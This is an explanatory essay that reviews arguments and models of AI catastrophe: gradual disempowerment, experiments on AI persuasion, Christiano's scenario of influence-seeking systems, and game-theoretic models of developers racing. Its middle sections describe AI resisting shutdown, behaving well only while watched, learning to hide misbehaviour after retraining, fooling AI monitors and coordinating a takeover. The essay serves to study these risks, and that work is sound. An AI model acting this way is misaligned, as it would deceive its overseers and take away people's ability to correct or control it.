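In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit considers a world in which everybody has an AI representative, but companies and states can afford better ones. Today, someone who sues a large corporation faces other people and may outwit them. A cheap personal AI would have less chance against the best system the corporation could buy. The corporation's systems could also work together closely, while millions of personal ones pursued different aims. Kulveit still thinks personal representatives would help, but he thinks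 people also need a state designed to protect their power. He has little experimental evidence because his group cut back its tests of bargaining between AIs for lack of funding.

This reply works better for ordinary citizens than for presidents and chief executives, who would have the best advisers. It is harder to say whether leaders would want to hear the truth. Davidson argues against his own position by imagining about 20 leading AI developers and hundreds of companies that sell products based on their models. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so sellers put less and less effort into making it truthful. The AI remains accurate wherever people can check but plays down distant risks, and people treat warnings as attacks on their way of life.

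Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still thinks models that are honest about things people can check might also be honest about things they can't, and that developers could keep truthful models for their own use. His scenario supports the argument about competition more directly than *Gradual Disempowerment* does, because it relies on the kind of weakly aligned systems customers would reward.

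He also argues that a slow problem leaves time to solve it. Millions of AI researchers could work on alignment for years during the decline, so better systems might soon replace those that were only moderately aligned. This would fail if people couldn't distinguish real progress on alignment from work that merely looked like progress, which is Christiano's measurement problem again. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this problem.

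### Ordinary capitalism and public resistance

Much of the gradual route sounds like a familiar complaint about capitalism. Companies already manipulate customers and capture regulators, and few people would call that an existential catastrophe. Christiano grants that in the short term the process would not look very different from corporate lobbying, and that people could reasonably ask whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

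For now, though, a dishonest company has to rely on human employees, who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and the regulators it tries to fool are roughly as clever as its own staff. Christiano expects AI to end this equality. But societies have often regulated companies that knew far more about their own business than any official did, so AI would have to make correction practically impossible, not just widen the existing gap in knowledge.

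Jedlička thinks such scenarios underestimate people's reactions. He finds that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He compares public expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who expect their bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Fear of AI could likewise produce mass movements and political conflict before the technology had the effects people feared.

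This criticism applies less to Christiano and Critch, who both include opposition in their scenarios and expect it to fail. Christiano predicts popular movements for reform that mostly aim at the wrong things. In one of Critch's versions, citizens ask their governments to shut the production web down, but the governments find that this would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Jedlička's historical examples make it hard to believe that people would do nothing, but they cannot show whether resistance would come early enough or succeed.

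### Testing AI persuasion on real people

Christiano predicts that human reasoning will eventually be unable to compete with manipulation that improves through trial and error. This part of his account can be tested experimentally, and two sets of experiments from 2026 at first seem to give conflicting evidence about it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters remained less persuasive than the AI even after being coached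 with its help.

The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and talking to the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. It wrote almost 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. AI can therefore persuade people without informing them, much as Christiano feared. Limiting message length would be a simple remedy, but a campaign that did this while its rivals did not would persuade fewer voters than they would.

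But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

Participants in those experiments had agreed to a long conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot, let people use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

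Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open one. The chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about economics.

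Users partly noticed the manipulation. They rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company would lose customers this way, so competition could discourage manipulation that users notice.

These results count against the idea that today's chatbots can easily reshape opinion in secret, but they are weaker evidence about Christiano's long-run prediction. Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot a deliberately restrained instruction and did not train it on which arguments had worked. A company that trained its systems for years to keep users happy might find subtler methods, or might learn that flattery is more profitable than argument. Neither set of experiments examined what happens when AI systems also supply the news and advice people would use to check a claim.

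### Why a slow loss could be permanent

A slow decline gives people many chances to reverse it, so we need to explain why it would become permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a series of reasonable decisions could together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change objectives. People might then discover the problem only after losing the means to correct it.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to take work back from AI. There may be no other comparably efficient way to do the work, so giving up AI would require a difficult agreement among everyone who relies on it. People may also be unsure whether things are going badly until the AI systems are powerful enough to stop them from changing course. He compared humanity to a very rich person whose orders somehow never lead to anything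 and who cannot find out whom to hold responsible.

Christiano expects this quiet version only if people don't push back very hard. If they did, he thinks violent conflict could follow. A determined attempt to recover control might therefore turn the gradual route into a sudden one.

People's values could also change. Christiano worries that AI will influence how people discuss what they want, and that a society that has gone down a bad path may be content with where it ends up. Nobody outside it could tell it to try again. This kind of permanence is the hardest to assess, because every generation's values differ from those of its ancestors, often for the better. A society that had lost something important could recover it if enough people still wanted to and had the power to act. The loss would be permanent only if one of those conditions failed for good, and so far there are only arguments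 about how that could happen.

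## The sudden route: catastrophic action by deployed systems

People could also lose control quickly. Part II of *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that do useful work for years, until society depends on them, and then stop doing what people want, many at around the same time. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano pictures AI running factories and data centres, writing most software, handling lawsuits and making most financial trades. He calls the talk's conclusions somewhat speculative and puts their likelihood in the tens of percent.

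### Why training might produce influence-seeking systems

An influence-seeking system behaves well in training or use because doing so gains it resources or trust that it can use for other ends. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply feelings or hostility. Christiano compares such systems to living organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Anything that tends to expand its own influence will probably gain a lot of it unless something competes with or suppresses it.

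Training could produce such a system by accident. Suppose a developer wants an AI to buy supplies for a company, and training could lead to either of two versions with equally good scores. One version aims for low prices. The other aims to control as large a budget as possible, and it gets low prices because people give bigger budgets to systems that save money. The developer sees only the scores, so they have no reason to prefer the first version.

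Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. One reason to worry is that resources and trust are useful for almost any purpose, so many different aims could lead to influence-seeking, while the developer intended only one narrow aim. But the number of possible aims is weak evidence by itself, because training doesn't pick among them at random. It changes a network gradually, and the network might learn roughly the right aim while it is still too simple to plan for anything else. Christiano finds this somewhat reassuring, but once a network is sophisticated enough, a slight increase in influence-seeking could improve its score as much as a slightly better understanding of the task.

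He thinks it very plausible that developers would get influence-seeking systems if they made no special effort to avoid them. He also thinks it possible, though less likely, that developers would get such systems almost every time even if they tried hard to prevent it.

In the talk, Christiano adds a second way to reach the same result. As work becomes harder for people to follow, developers will increasingly train systems on outcomes, by letting a system act and then scoring what happened. A system trained this way might come to pursue the score itself, and it could then get a high score by taking control away from the people who give the scores.

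### Why good behaviour would be weak evidence

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is influence-seeking. If such a system would fail each test half the time and a sound one would always pass, ten passes in a row should lower the inspector's estimate to about 0.01%. But if an influence-seeking system would pass every test that a sound one passes, the estimate should stay at 10% however many tests the system passes.

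Rewarding good behaviour could make matters worse. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest and helpful, seeming honest and helpful becomes the best way to gain influence. Careless tests make this easier because a system only has to pass them.

Better monitoring would help as long as the monitors understood more than the systems they watched. Once people can no longer follow the work, they will need AI to do the monitoring too, and training could make the monitors influence-seeking for the same reasons. Even in optimistic futures, Christiano expects good AI to keep bad AI in check, but people would then have to trust monitors they couldn't fully check.

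### How a shock could spread

An influence-seeking system has reason to keep doing useful work as long as people can switch off and replace systems that misbehave, because it would lose the influence it has gained. Christiano still expects occasional failures, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears, or a policing system that resists when officials try to shut it down. The incentives change once society depends on these systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together.

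He thinks an unrecoverable failure would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. Each failure would then make others more likely. For example, a cyberattack might cut power to a large region, exposing automated delivery and trading systems to conditions unlike anything in their training. Some would fail unintentionally, and others would stop doing their jobs because nobody could correct them any longer. Shops would run out of food and frightened people would stay away from work, so the systems that run hospitals and police forces would face even stranger conditions.

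Christiano admits that from the outside this might look like any other breakdown of a complicated society. Engineers can restore a power grid after an ordinary blackout, but recovering from this breakdown would also mean dealing with powerful systems that pursue their own aims and are probably too sophisticated to remove.

He also describes a quieter version without any visible disaster. As armies, police forces and government offices become more automated, their leaders' control depends on more and more software. One day a general gives an order and nothing happens. The government panics, but its response has to pass through the same systems and may fail in the same way. Christiano told Filan that unless people are very careful, AI will end up running most of the militaries that matter. Influence-seeking systems could also gain control through legal means or persuasion.

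Christiano says any precise story of this kind is bound to be very unlikely. The general claim holds if any one of many possible stories comes true, but that also makes it hard to test.

### What competition adds to misalignment

The sudden route requires misaligned systems. If every system were aligned, hurried deployment might still cause terrible outages, but the systems would not resist repair. A monopoly could also release a misaligned system without pressure from competitors. Competition affects how long developers test their systems, how much people rely on them, and how readily a company withdraws one that seems suspicious.

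Shortening tests matters most for ordinary faults. If each day of testing has a 1% chance of exposing a fault, three months will find it about 60% of the time and two weeks only 13%. But an influence-seeking system that behaves well in every test will pass whether testing lasts two weeks or three months. To catch it, the company would need better tests, and research on those is easy to postpone when a rival is about to release its own product.

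Competition among the companies that use AI also leads them to rely on it more widely and sooner, before anyone has seen how it behaves with the authority they give it. A bank that lets an AI approve loans without waiting for an employee can answer applicants in seconds, and banks that still require an employee's approval may lose business.

Withdrawing a deployed model is expensive. Suppose a model earns its developer $20 billion a year, and the company learns that the model behaved strangely in one customer's warehouse. Withdrawing it for three months would cost $5 billion in sales, and some customers would move to a rival whose model might have the same fault. A monopoly would also lose the sales, but it would keep most of its customers. Christiano expects people to understand the general danger without being able to say how large it is. An engineer would therefore find it hard to argue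 for giving up a known $5 billion.

Many customers may also choose the same few models. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can be bad for everyone even when it looks best to each customer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result: when decision-makers share one scoring rule, their mistakes coincide, and society can be worse off than with less precise but independent judgements. Each customer's choice imposes an added risk of general failure on others.

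### A thousand systems or a thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 AI systems run important services, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing seriously in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one system fails is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). When one fails, the others keep working, and everyone learns that this kind of failure can happen.

If all 1,000 systems are instead copies of one model and fail together, the chance of a failure in a given year is only 0.1%, but a failure stops every service. On average, one system fails per year in both cases, so an insurer who looked only at the average would see no difference. The table also includes a market split equally among three independent models.

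| Systems in use | Chance of any failure in a year | Systems lost in one failure | Chance of ten years without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent systems | 63% | 1 | under 0.01% |
| Copies of three models | 0.3% | about 333 | 97% |
| Copies of one model | 0.1% | 1,000 | 99% |

Concentrated markets may therefore give fewer warnings. A decade without a failure would be very unlikely among independent systems unless they were much safer than people thought, but it is the expected result among copies of one model, whether or not the model has the flaw. Someone who began with even odds that the flaw exists should still put the chance at just under 50% after the copies have run for ten years without a failure.

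Real markets resemble the lower rows more than the first. Training a leading model costs far more than running another copy, so most businesses rent one and adapt it to their needs. Ajeya Cotra describes the extreme case in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, a post on the blog Cold Takes. In her scenario, one company trains a single model called Alex and deploys many copies.

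According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), an empirical study of errors in AI forecasts, institutions that use the same model lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. Using different models only partly solves this problem. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite earlier findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. In their own study of 38 models, those that produced text in more similar ways tended to share more wrong answers. Groups of five models chosen for their differences, with answers decided by vote, gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. These results come from test questions, so they show that models share mistakes but not that they would share a dangerous aim.

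The example with copies also assumes that something triggers the flaw in all 1,000 at once. If the trigger is an unusual invoice, one copy will probably receive one before the rest, because the copies work in different places. The developer can then repair all of them together. Copying therefore helps with faults that depend on local circumstances, but it is dangerous when a fault depends on something all the copies face at the same time, such as a war or a widespread loss of human control.

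Concentration also has causes other than competition, and competition can reduce it. A monopoly would put every customer in the bottom row of the table, while a rival with a truly different model would move some of them out. This benefit shrinks if rivals copy whichever training method worked first, which is the cheapest way to catch up.

### Whether smaller failures would come first

Early influence-seeking systems should be clumsy. Some would probably get caught trying to seize money or computing power, so developers would see the danger while it was still small. Christiano largely agrees. He said in his talk that if the problem is real, there is a very good chance of producing fairly compelling demonstrations of it in a laboratory, and he also expects strange failures in ordinary use.

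Christiano is less confident about what developers would do next. The obvious response is to train a system not to repeat whatever it did wrong. The system might then learn to behave well or to misbehave only when nobody can correct it, and he doesn't know which is more likely.

Suppose there are 100 influence-seeking systems. Ninety misbehave whenever they could gain something, and ten wait for a chance to do something people couldn't reverse. Developers catch the ninety and retrain them. Eighty become sound, but the other ten learn to wait. Visible misbehaviour falls to zero, while the number of systems that are waiting doubles from ten to twenty. The retraining has done a lot of good, but people who judge by the number of incidents will think all 100 systems are sound, and may give the twenty that are waiting more power.

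If engineers can easily fix small failures, there may also never be a medium-sized failure that alarms the public before a catastrophic one.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, argues that if AI changes the world too fast, catastrophe may come before any warning, and if it changes the world too slowly, people may ignore the warnings, as they did for decades with climate change. Clarke is very unsure where AI falls between these extremes, but suspects that faster progress is worse because institutions respond slowly even after an alarming event. He suggests deciding in advance what would count as an early warning and who should respond to it.

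Companies also have to be willing to give something up in response to a warning. Christiano doubted that people would abandon language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family. A developer that stopped selling its model after such an incident would lose customers to rivals who called the behavior a bug and fixed it within a day. Warnings are therefore most useful when they lead to a rule that binds all developers.

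### Whether separate systems would act together

A thousand systems with different jobs have no obvious reason to turn on people at the same moment. A system that did so alone would risk losing its influence, and the others could report or stop it. Christiano agrees that this usually keeps one misbehaving system from being a problem in a world full of AI. But he thinks the situation resembles a revolt, in which each person's willingness to join depends on how many others seem likely to.

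Suppose that 1,000 AI systems can take control only if at least 60% of them join the attempt, and that people will switch off every system that joins a failed attempt. Each system then does best to join if it expects enough of the others to join, and to keep working otherwise. The same systems could therefore stay peaceful for years or revolt together.

A war might distract people so much that a revolt by 20% of the systems would be enough. If 20% then broke down for innocent reasons, the rest might treat this as the start of a successful revolt. All of them could react to the same public events, so they would not need a secret plan. Christiano concludes that peace becomes less stable as takeover becomes easier.

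This reasoning assumes that the systems have compatible aims. They might instead fight each other for control, although people could still suffer badly in such a fight. The reasoning also assumes that few of the systems are well aligned, since well-aligned systems would side with people. If developers all use similar training methods, their systems may be mostly aligned or mostly misaligned. Similar methods would therefore make a general revolt more likely if they are bad and almost rule it out if they are good.

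Nearly identical agents can misbehave together, as hundreds did in a 2026 hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face that Tieman and Markou mention. It is less clear whether systems from rival companies, with different training and customers, would do the same.

### Ordinary losses or a takeover

Economists have long studied what happens when a person (the principal) pays someone else (the agent) to act for them but cannot see everything the agent does. The agent might take long lunches or choose a supplier who does them favours. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses this research to argue against Christiano.

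Hanson expects losses of this kind to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If an agent produces $100 and wastes $10, a more capable one might produce $200 and waste $20, which raises the principal's share from $90 to $180. Christiano's scenario requires the losses to grow so much faster than the benefits that people end up far worse off, and Hanson knows of nothing in the research that supports this. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still tend to predict modest losses.

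Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help running a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do better with stupid advisers than with clever ones, and Hanson suspects the child would do better with clever ones. He thinks anyone who says AI is a special case has to show why.

One awkward historical example is Edward V, who became king of England at twelve in 1483 and within three months lost the throne to the uncle who was supposed to protect him. But adults have lost thrones too, so one would have to compare how often child and adult monarchs were overthrown to learn anything about the effect of clever advisers.

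A better reply is that Christiano's argument doesn't require unusually large losses while the systems are doing their jobs. An adviser who steals 5% of the treasury every year may still leave the kingdom richer than an honest fool would. The danger is what the adviser can do with that money, and with the officials whose loyalty it bought, once the guards stop obeying the king. Standard principal-agent models measure losses like the 5%, but they mostly assume that courts will enforce the contract, and the sudden route begins when nobody can enforce it. They also tend to assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, and seldom include a principal who is less capable than the agent.

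Hanson could answer that people would stop using agents they couldn't control. Stopping would protect them if they discovered the problem in time and could still manage without the agents.

His own list of what makes agents hard to manage also partly supports Christiano. Problems get worse when agents can hide more of what they know and do, and when they can coordinate more easily. Both could be true of AI systems that work faster than people can follow and share the same training. But agents also cause more trouble when they are hard to replace, and a copy of a widely available model is easy to replace unless all the alternatives have the same flaw.

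Researchers have since applied the economics of agency directly to AI. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines it with the law on human agents to analyse assistants that carry out tasks with little supervision. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply it to a supervising AI that assigns work to other AIs. They argue that workers knowing things the supervisor doesn't is harmless if their incentives match the supervisor's, but leads to losses otherwise. Hanson's objection therefore gives good reason to expect costly but ordinary problems from AI agents, but is much less informative about what happens if enforcement breaks down.

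### How dependence removes the way back

Clarke's paper is about the gradual route, but the dependence on AI it describes would also make a sudden failure much harder to survive. Clarke suggests that if research showed that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would probably modify the grid or attack the research, but they would hardly give up electricity. With AI, people might also lose the skills to replace it. If machines do most of the work of doctors and lawyers, there is little reason to pay for medical and law schools. Clarke compares this to early farmers, who could not easily return to hunting and gathering because their populations had grown and they had probably forgotten some of the necessary skills.

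Suppose a region needs at least half its usual food deliveries to avoid hunger. In the first year after an AI takes over planning the deliveries, former dispatchers can still arrange 70% of them by hand, so people can get through a month-long failure of the AI. Ten years later, most of the dispatchers have retired and the rest can arrange only 10%. The same failure would now cause a famine, even if the AI is no more likely to fail.

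Competition helps remove this reserve. A delivery company that keeps 200 trained dispatchers must pay them every year, so a rival that dismisses its own can charge less. While the systems perform well, the reserve looks like waste. If the gradual route has also left the region with many misleading metrics, officials may not know how little people could still do without the systems.

Humanity could recover even from a famine across a whole region. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, so some might adapt even to an unprecedented global disaster. The sudden route would end in an existential catastrophe only if dependence on AI were so widespread that no unaffected region could rebuild the rest, or if the surviving systems prevented rebuilding. Christiano expects the second. He told Filan to imagine ten bad employees for every human being,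 some of them in the army. A society that kept enough people able to grow food, run power stations and command soldiers without AI would be much safer, but companies and governments would have to keep paying those people through all the years when nothing went wrong.

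## Mathematical models of competing developers

The earlier replaceability calculation assumed a fixed 90% chance that a rival would release a risky system. In practice, each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Researchers use game theory to analyze such interdependent decisions, often by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. Two companies that each test for two weeks are in equilibrium if neither would do better with a longer or shorter test while the other kept to two weeks. Both might prefer that each test for three months, but neither can bring that about on its own.

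Five models apply this idea to AI developers. In all of them, rational companies can take more risk than they would if they decided together. The models differ on how large this extra risk gets and whether companies can avoid it, mainly because of different assumptions about what companies give up for safety, who suffers the harm and what the company in second place receives.

### Giving up safety to finish first

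Armstrong and colleagues wrote the oldest model in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2016. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

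The larger μ is, the more skill matters relative to recklessness. If μ is 10, a team that abandons all its precautions gains one point, while skill can be worth up to ten. If μ is 0.1, the least careful team nearly always wins.

A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Companies can have high enmity without hating each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the same idea to firms, suggests that a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because being first may bring only a modest advantage, or because a disaster may damage the wider economy that the firm cares about.

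Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, since researchers know their budgets but not how hard AI is to build. The teams then face the same choice, and in equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s. To find it, consider one team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, se. The expected gain is εse/μ.
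- The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety as long as the gain is larger than the loss. They stop when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5. Suppose both teams start at a safety level of 0.8. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains one percentage point in its chance of winning, worth 0.008, and loses 0.005 in extra risk. Both teams therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain has fallen to 0.005 and equals the loss. Neither gains an advantage, because both cut by the same amount. Each team's chance of ending up with a working AI falls from 40% to 25%, and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 50%.

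Five teams would reduce safety to s = 0.2, creating an 80% risk. Each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by being reckless. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would choose complete safety.

### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', the same balancing of gains and losses gives s = x/(en − e + 1), or x/2 for two teams with full enmity. The best possible team, with x = 1, chooses 0.5 as before, but every weaker team takes more risk. A team's low safety can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and a weak team will rarely win without taking more risk. The stronger team still wins, but the stronger of two has an average capability of 2/3 and therefore an average safety of 1/3, so the risk of disaster is 67%.

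If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. When the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just under s − Δ. Winning would then be worth roughly s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore lets the leader win as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1. The average capability gap between two teams is 1/3, so with full enmity (e = 1) the leader's safety again averages 1/3.

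The table gives the risk of disaster with μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, and this ignorance makes the most difference when enmity (e) is low. At e = 0.5, two teams without this information take no risks, but a team that knows its own capability is 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.2. When enmity is low, telling every team all the capabilities is less dangerous than telling each team only its own, because a runner-up that hardly minds losing won't try to overtake even a narrow leader.

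Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from about 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks with safety in this case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams could merge or agree on common aims, and that funders could favour lines of research in which carelessness adds little speed. But in their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other, and the race ends with a single winner. Companies that release a new AI system every few months can watch their rivals and change course, so the finding about information may not apply to them.

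### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

Armstrong's teams can never end up with less than 0, so they risk nothing by entering the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that may race even when they expect a loss from doing so. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom".

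If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. In a summary from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

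Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms have room to spend on safety as well as speed, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A government that restricts AI chips to slow the race could therefore increase the danger in a market with few firms and reduce it in a market with many. The leading group today is small, but nobody has measured the critical number.

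The model also suggests a selfish reason for companies to ask for regulation, because a limit on all of them relieves each one of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Bueno de Mesquita says such requests may not be purely public-spirited.

### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter anyone

The finance researcher David Tan reduces this logic to a few lines of algebra in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. His players are two states, but the same algebra works for two companies. Deploying AGI costs I. With probability π it works and produces a prize worth V, and otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. The player that deploys first is the leader. The follower receives a share, S, of any prize. Their expected payoffs are:

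- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it does not affect a player's choice between leading and following. If the follower gets nothing (S = 0), leading is better whenever πV is larger than I, however large D is.

Suppose the prize is $50 billion, deployment costs $6 billion, and the system has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost each company $100 billion. The leader expects to gain $30 billion from the prize but lose $40 billion to the catastrophe and $6 billion to deployment, a net loss of $16 billion. The follower expects to lose $40 billion, so a company that must either lead or follow will deploy. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe raises the expected loss to $56 billion for the leader and $80 billion for the follower, but leading is still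 better by $24 billion.

Tan calls the range of prizes large enough to make leading better than following, but too small to make deployment profitable, the "suicide region". In this example it runs from $10 billion to about $77 billion. Doubling the cost of catastrophe raises the upper end to about $143 billion, so the region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

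The cancellation holds only if the rival is sure to deploy when the company does not. Tan acknowledges that he assumes a race already under way, and contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide beforehand whether to race and can sustain restraint if misalignment would cost more than moving first would gain. In Tan's example, waiting costs the company $40 billion if the rival deploys, but nothing if the rival also waits. Deploying brings a certain loss of $16 billion, so the company should deploy only if it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to do so. That threshold rises to 70% when the cost of catastrophe doubles, so a worse catastrophe does deter a company that is unsure of its rival.

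A higher cost of catastrophe can make a company hurry rather than slow down if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose the company gives its own system a 60% chance of working and the rival's only 50%. Letting the rival go first would then add 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Avoiding that extra risk adds $10 billion to the value of going first if a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and $20 billion if it would cost $200 billion. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who could be right about their own systems but can't all be running the most careful company.

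Tan's main remedy besides liability is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 47% of the prize to make the leader as patient as the two players together would want. That is a large share, but the second-placed company in an ordinary market often keeps many customers. Even a 30% share would raise the smallest prize worth rushing for from $10 billion to $25 billion. The winner-takes-all assumption is much easier to defend for an AI system that gives its owner military dominance than for a better chatbot.

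### When two companies can slow down together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can react to each other. Each can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. While it is above the threshold, a disaster could strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits.

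A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate, β. Profits therefore grow by α − β a year if both companies race, but by only g(α − β) if both keep pace with the threshold. The companies discount future profits at rate r.

In the simplest version, the hazard, or yearly rate of disaster, is a constant, λ, whenever the leader is above the threshold. Suppose both companies start level with it and earn $1 billion a year. The expected value of their future profits, in billions, is then:

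- If both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- If both race: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

The hazard works like an extra discount rate, because each year of racing makes the company less likely to survive to collect later profits. Pacing is at least as good as racing when its denominator is no larger than racing's, which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). That is, the hazard from racing must be at least as large as the growth that both companies give up by pacing.

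If g = 0.6 and α − β = 0.10, profits grow by 10% a year in a race and by 6% at the safe pace, so racing is more valuable to a company only when the hazard is below 0.04, or about 4% a year. With a discount rate of 15%, keeping to the safe pace is worth $11.1 billion, while racing is worth $12.5 billion at a hazard of 3% and $10 billion at 5%. These companies count only their own profits. They would have more reason to slow down if they also counted the harm to other people.

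But a hazard above 4% isn't enough to end the race, because a company can't control what its rival does. If the rival will race regardless, a company just ahead of it that slows to the safe pace gives up growth of (1 − g)α, and the rival's progress reduces the company's profits whether or not it slows. With α at 0.25 and β at 0.15, slowing alone is better for the company only when the hazard is above 10%, and even then the safety lasts only until the rival catches up.

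Below a hazard of 4%, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. Above 10%, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 4% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At 7%, for example, both companies would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Each needs only a good reason to trust that the other will slow down, not a penalty large enough to make racing unprofitable. A common rule could provide that reason, and at this hazard the companies would have little incentive to break it as long as each could see the other keeping it.

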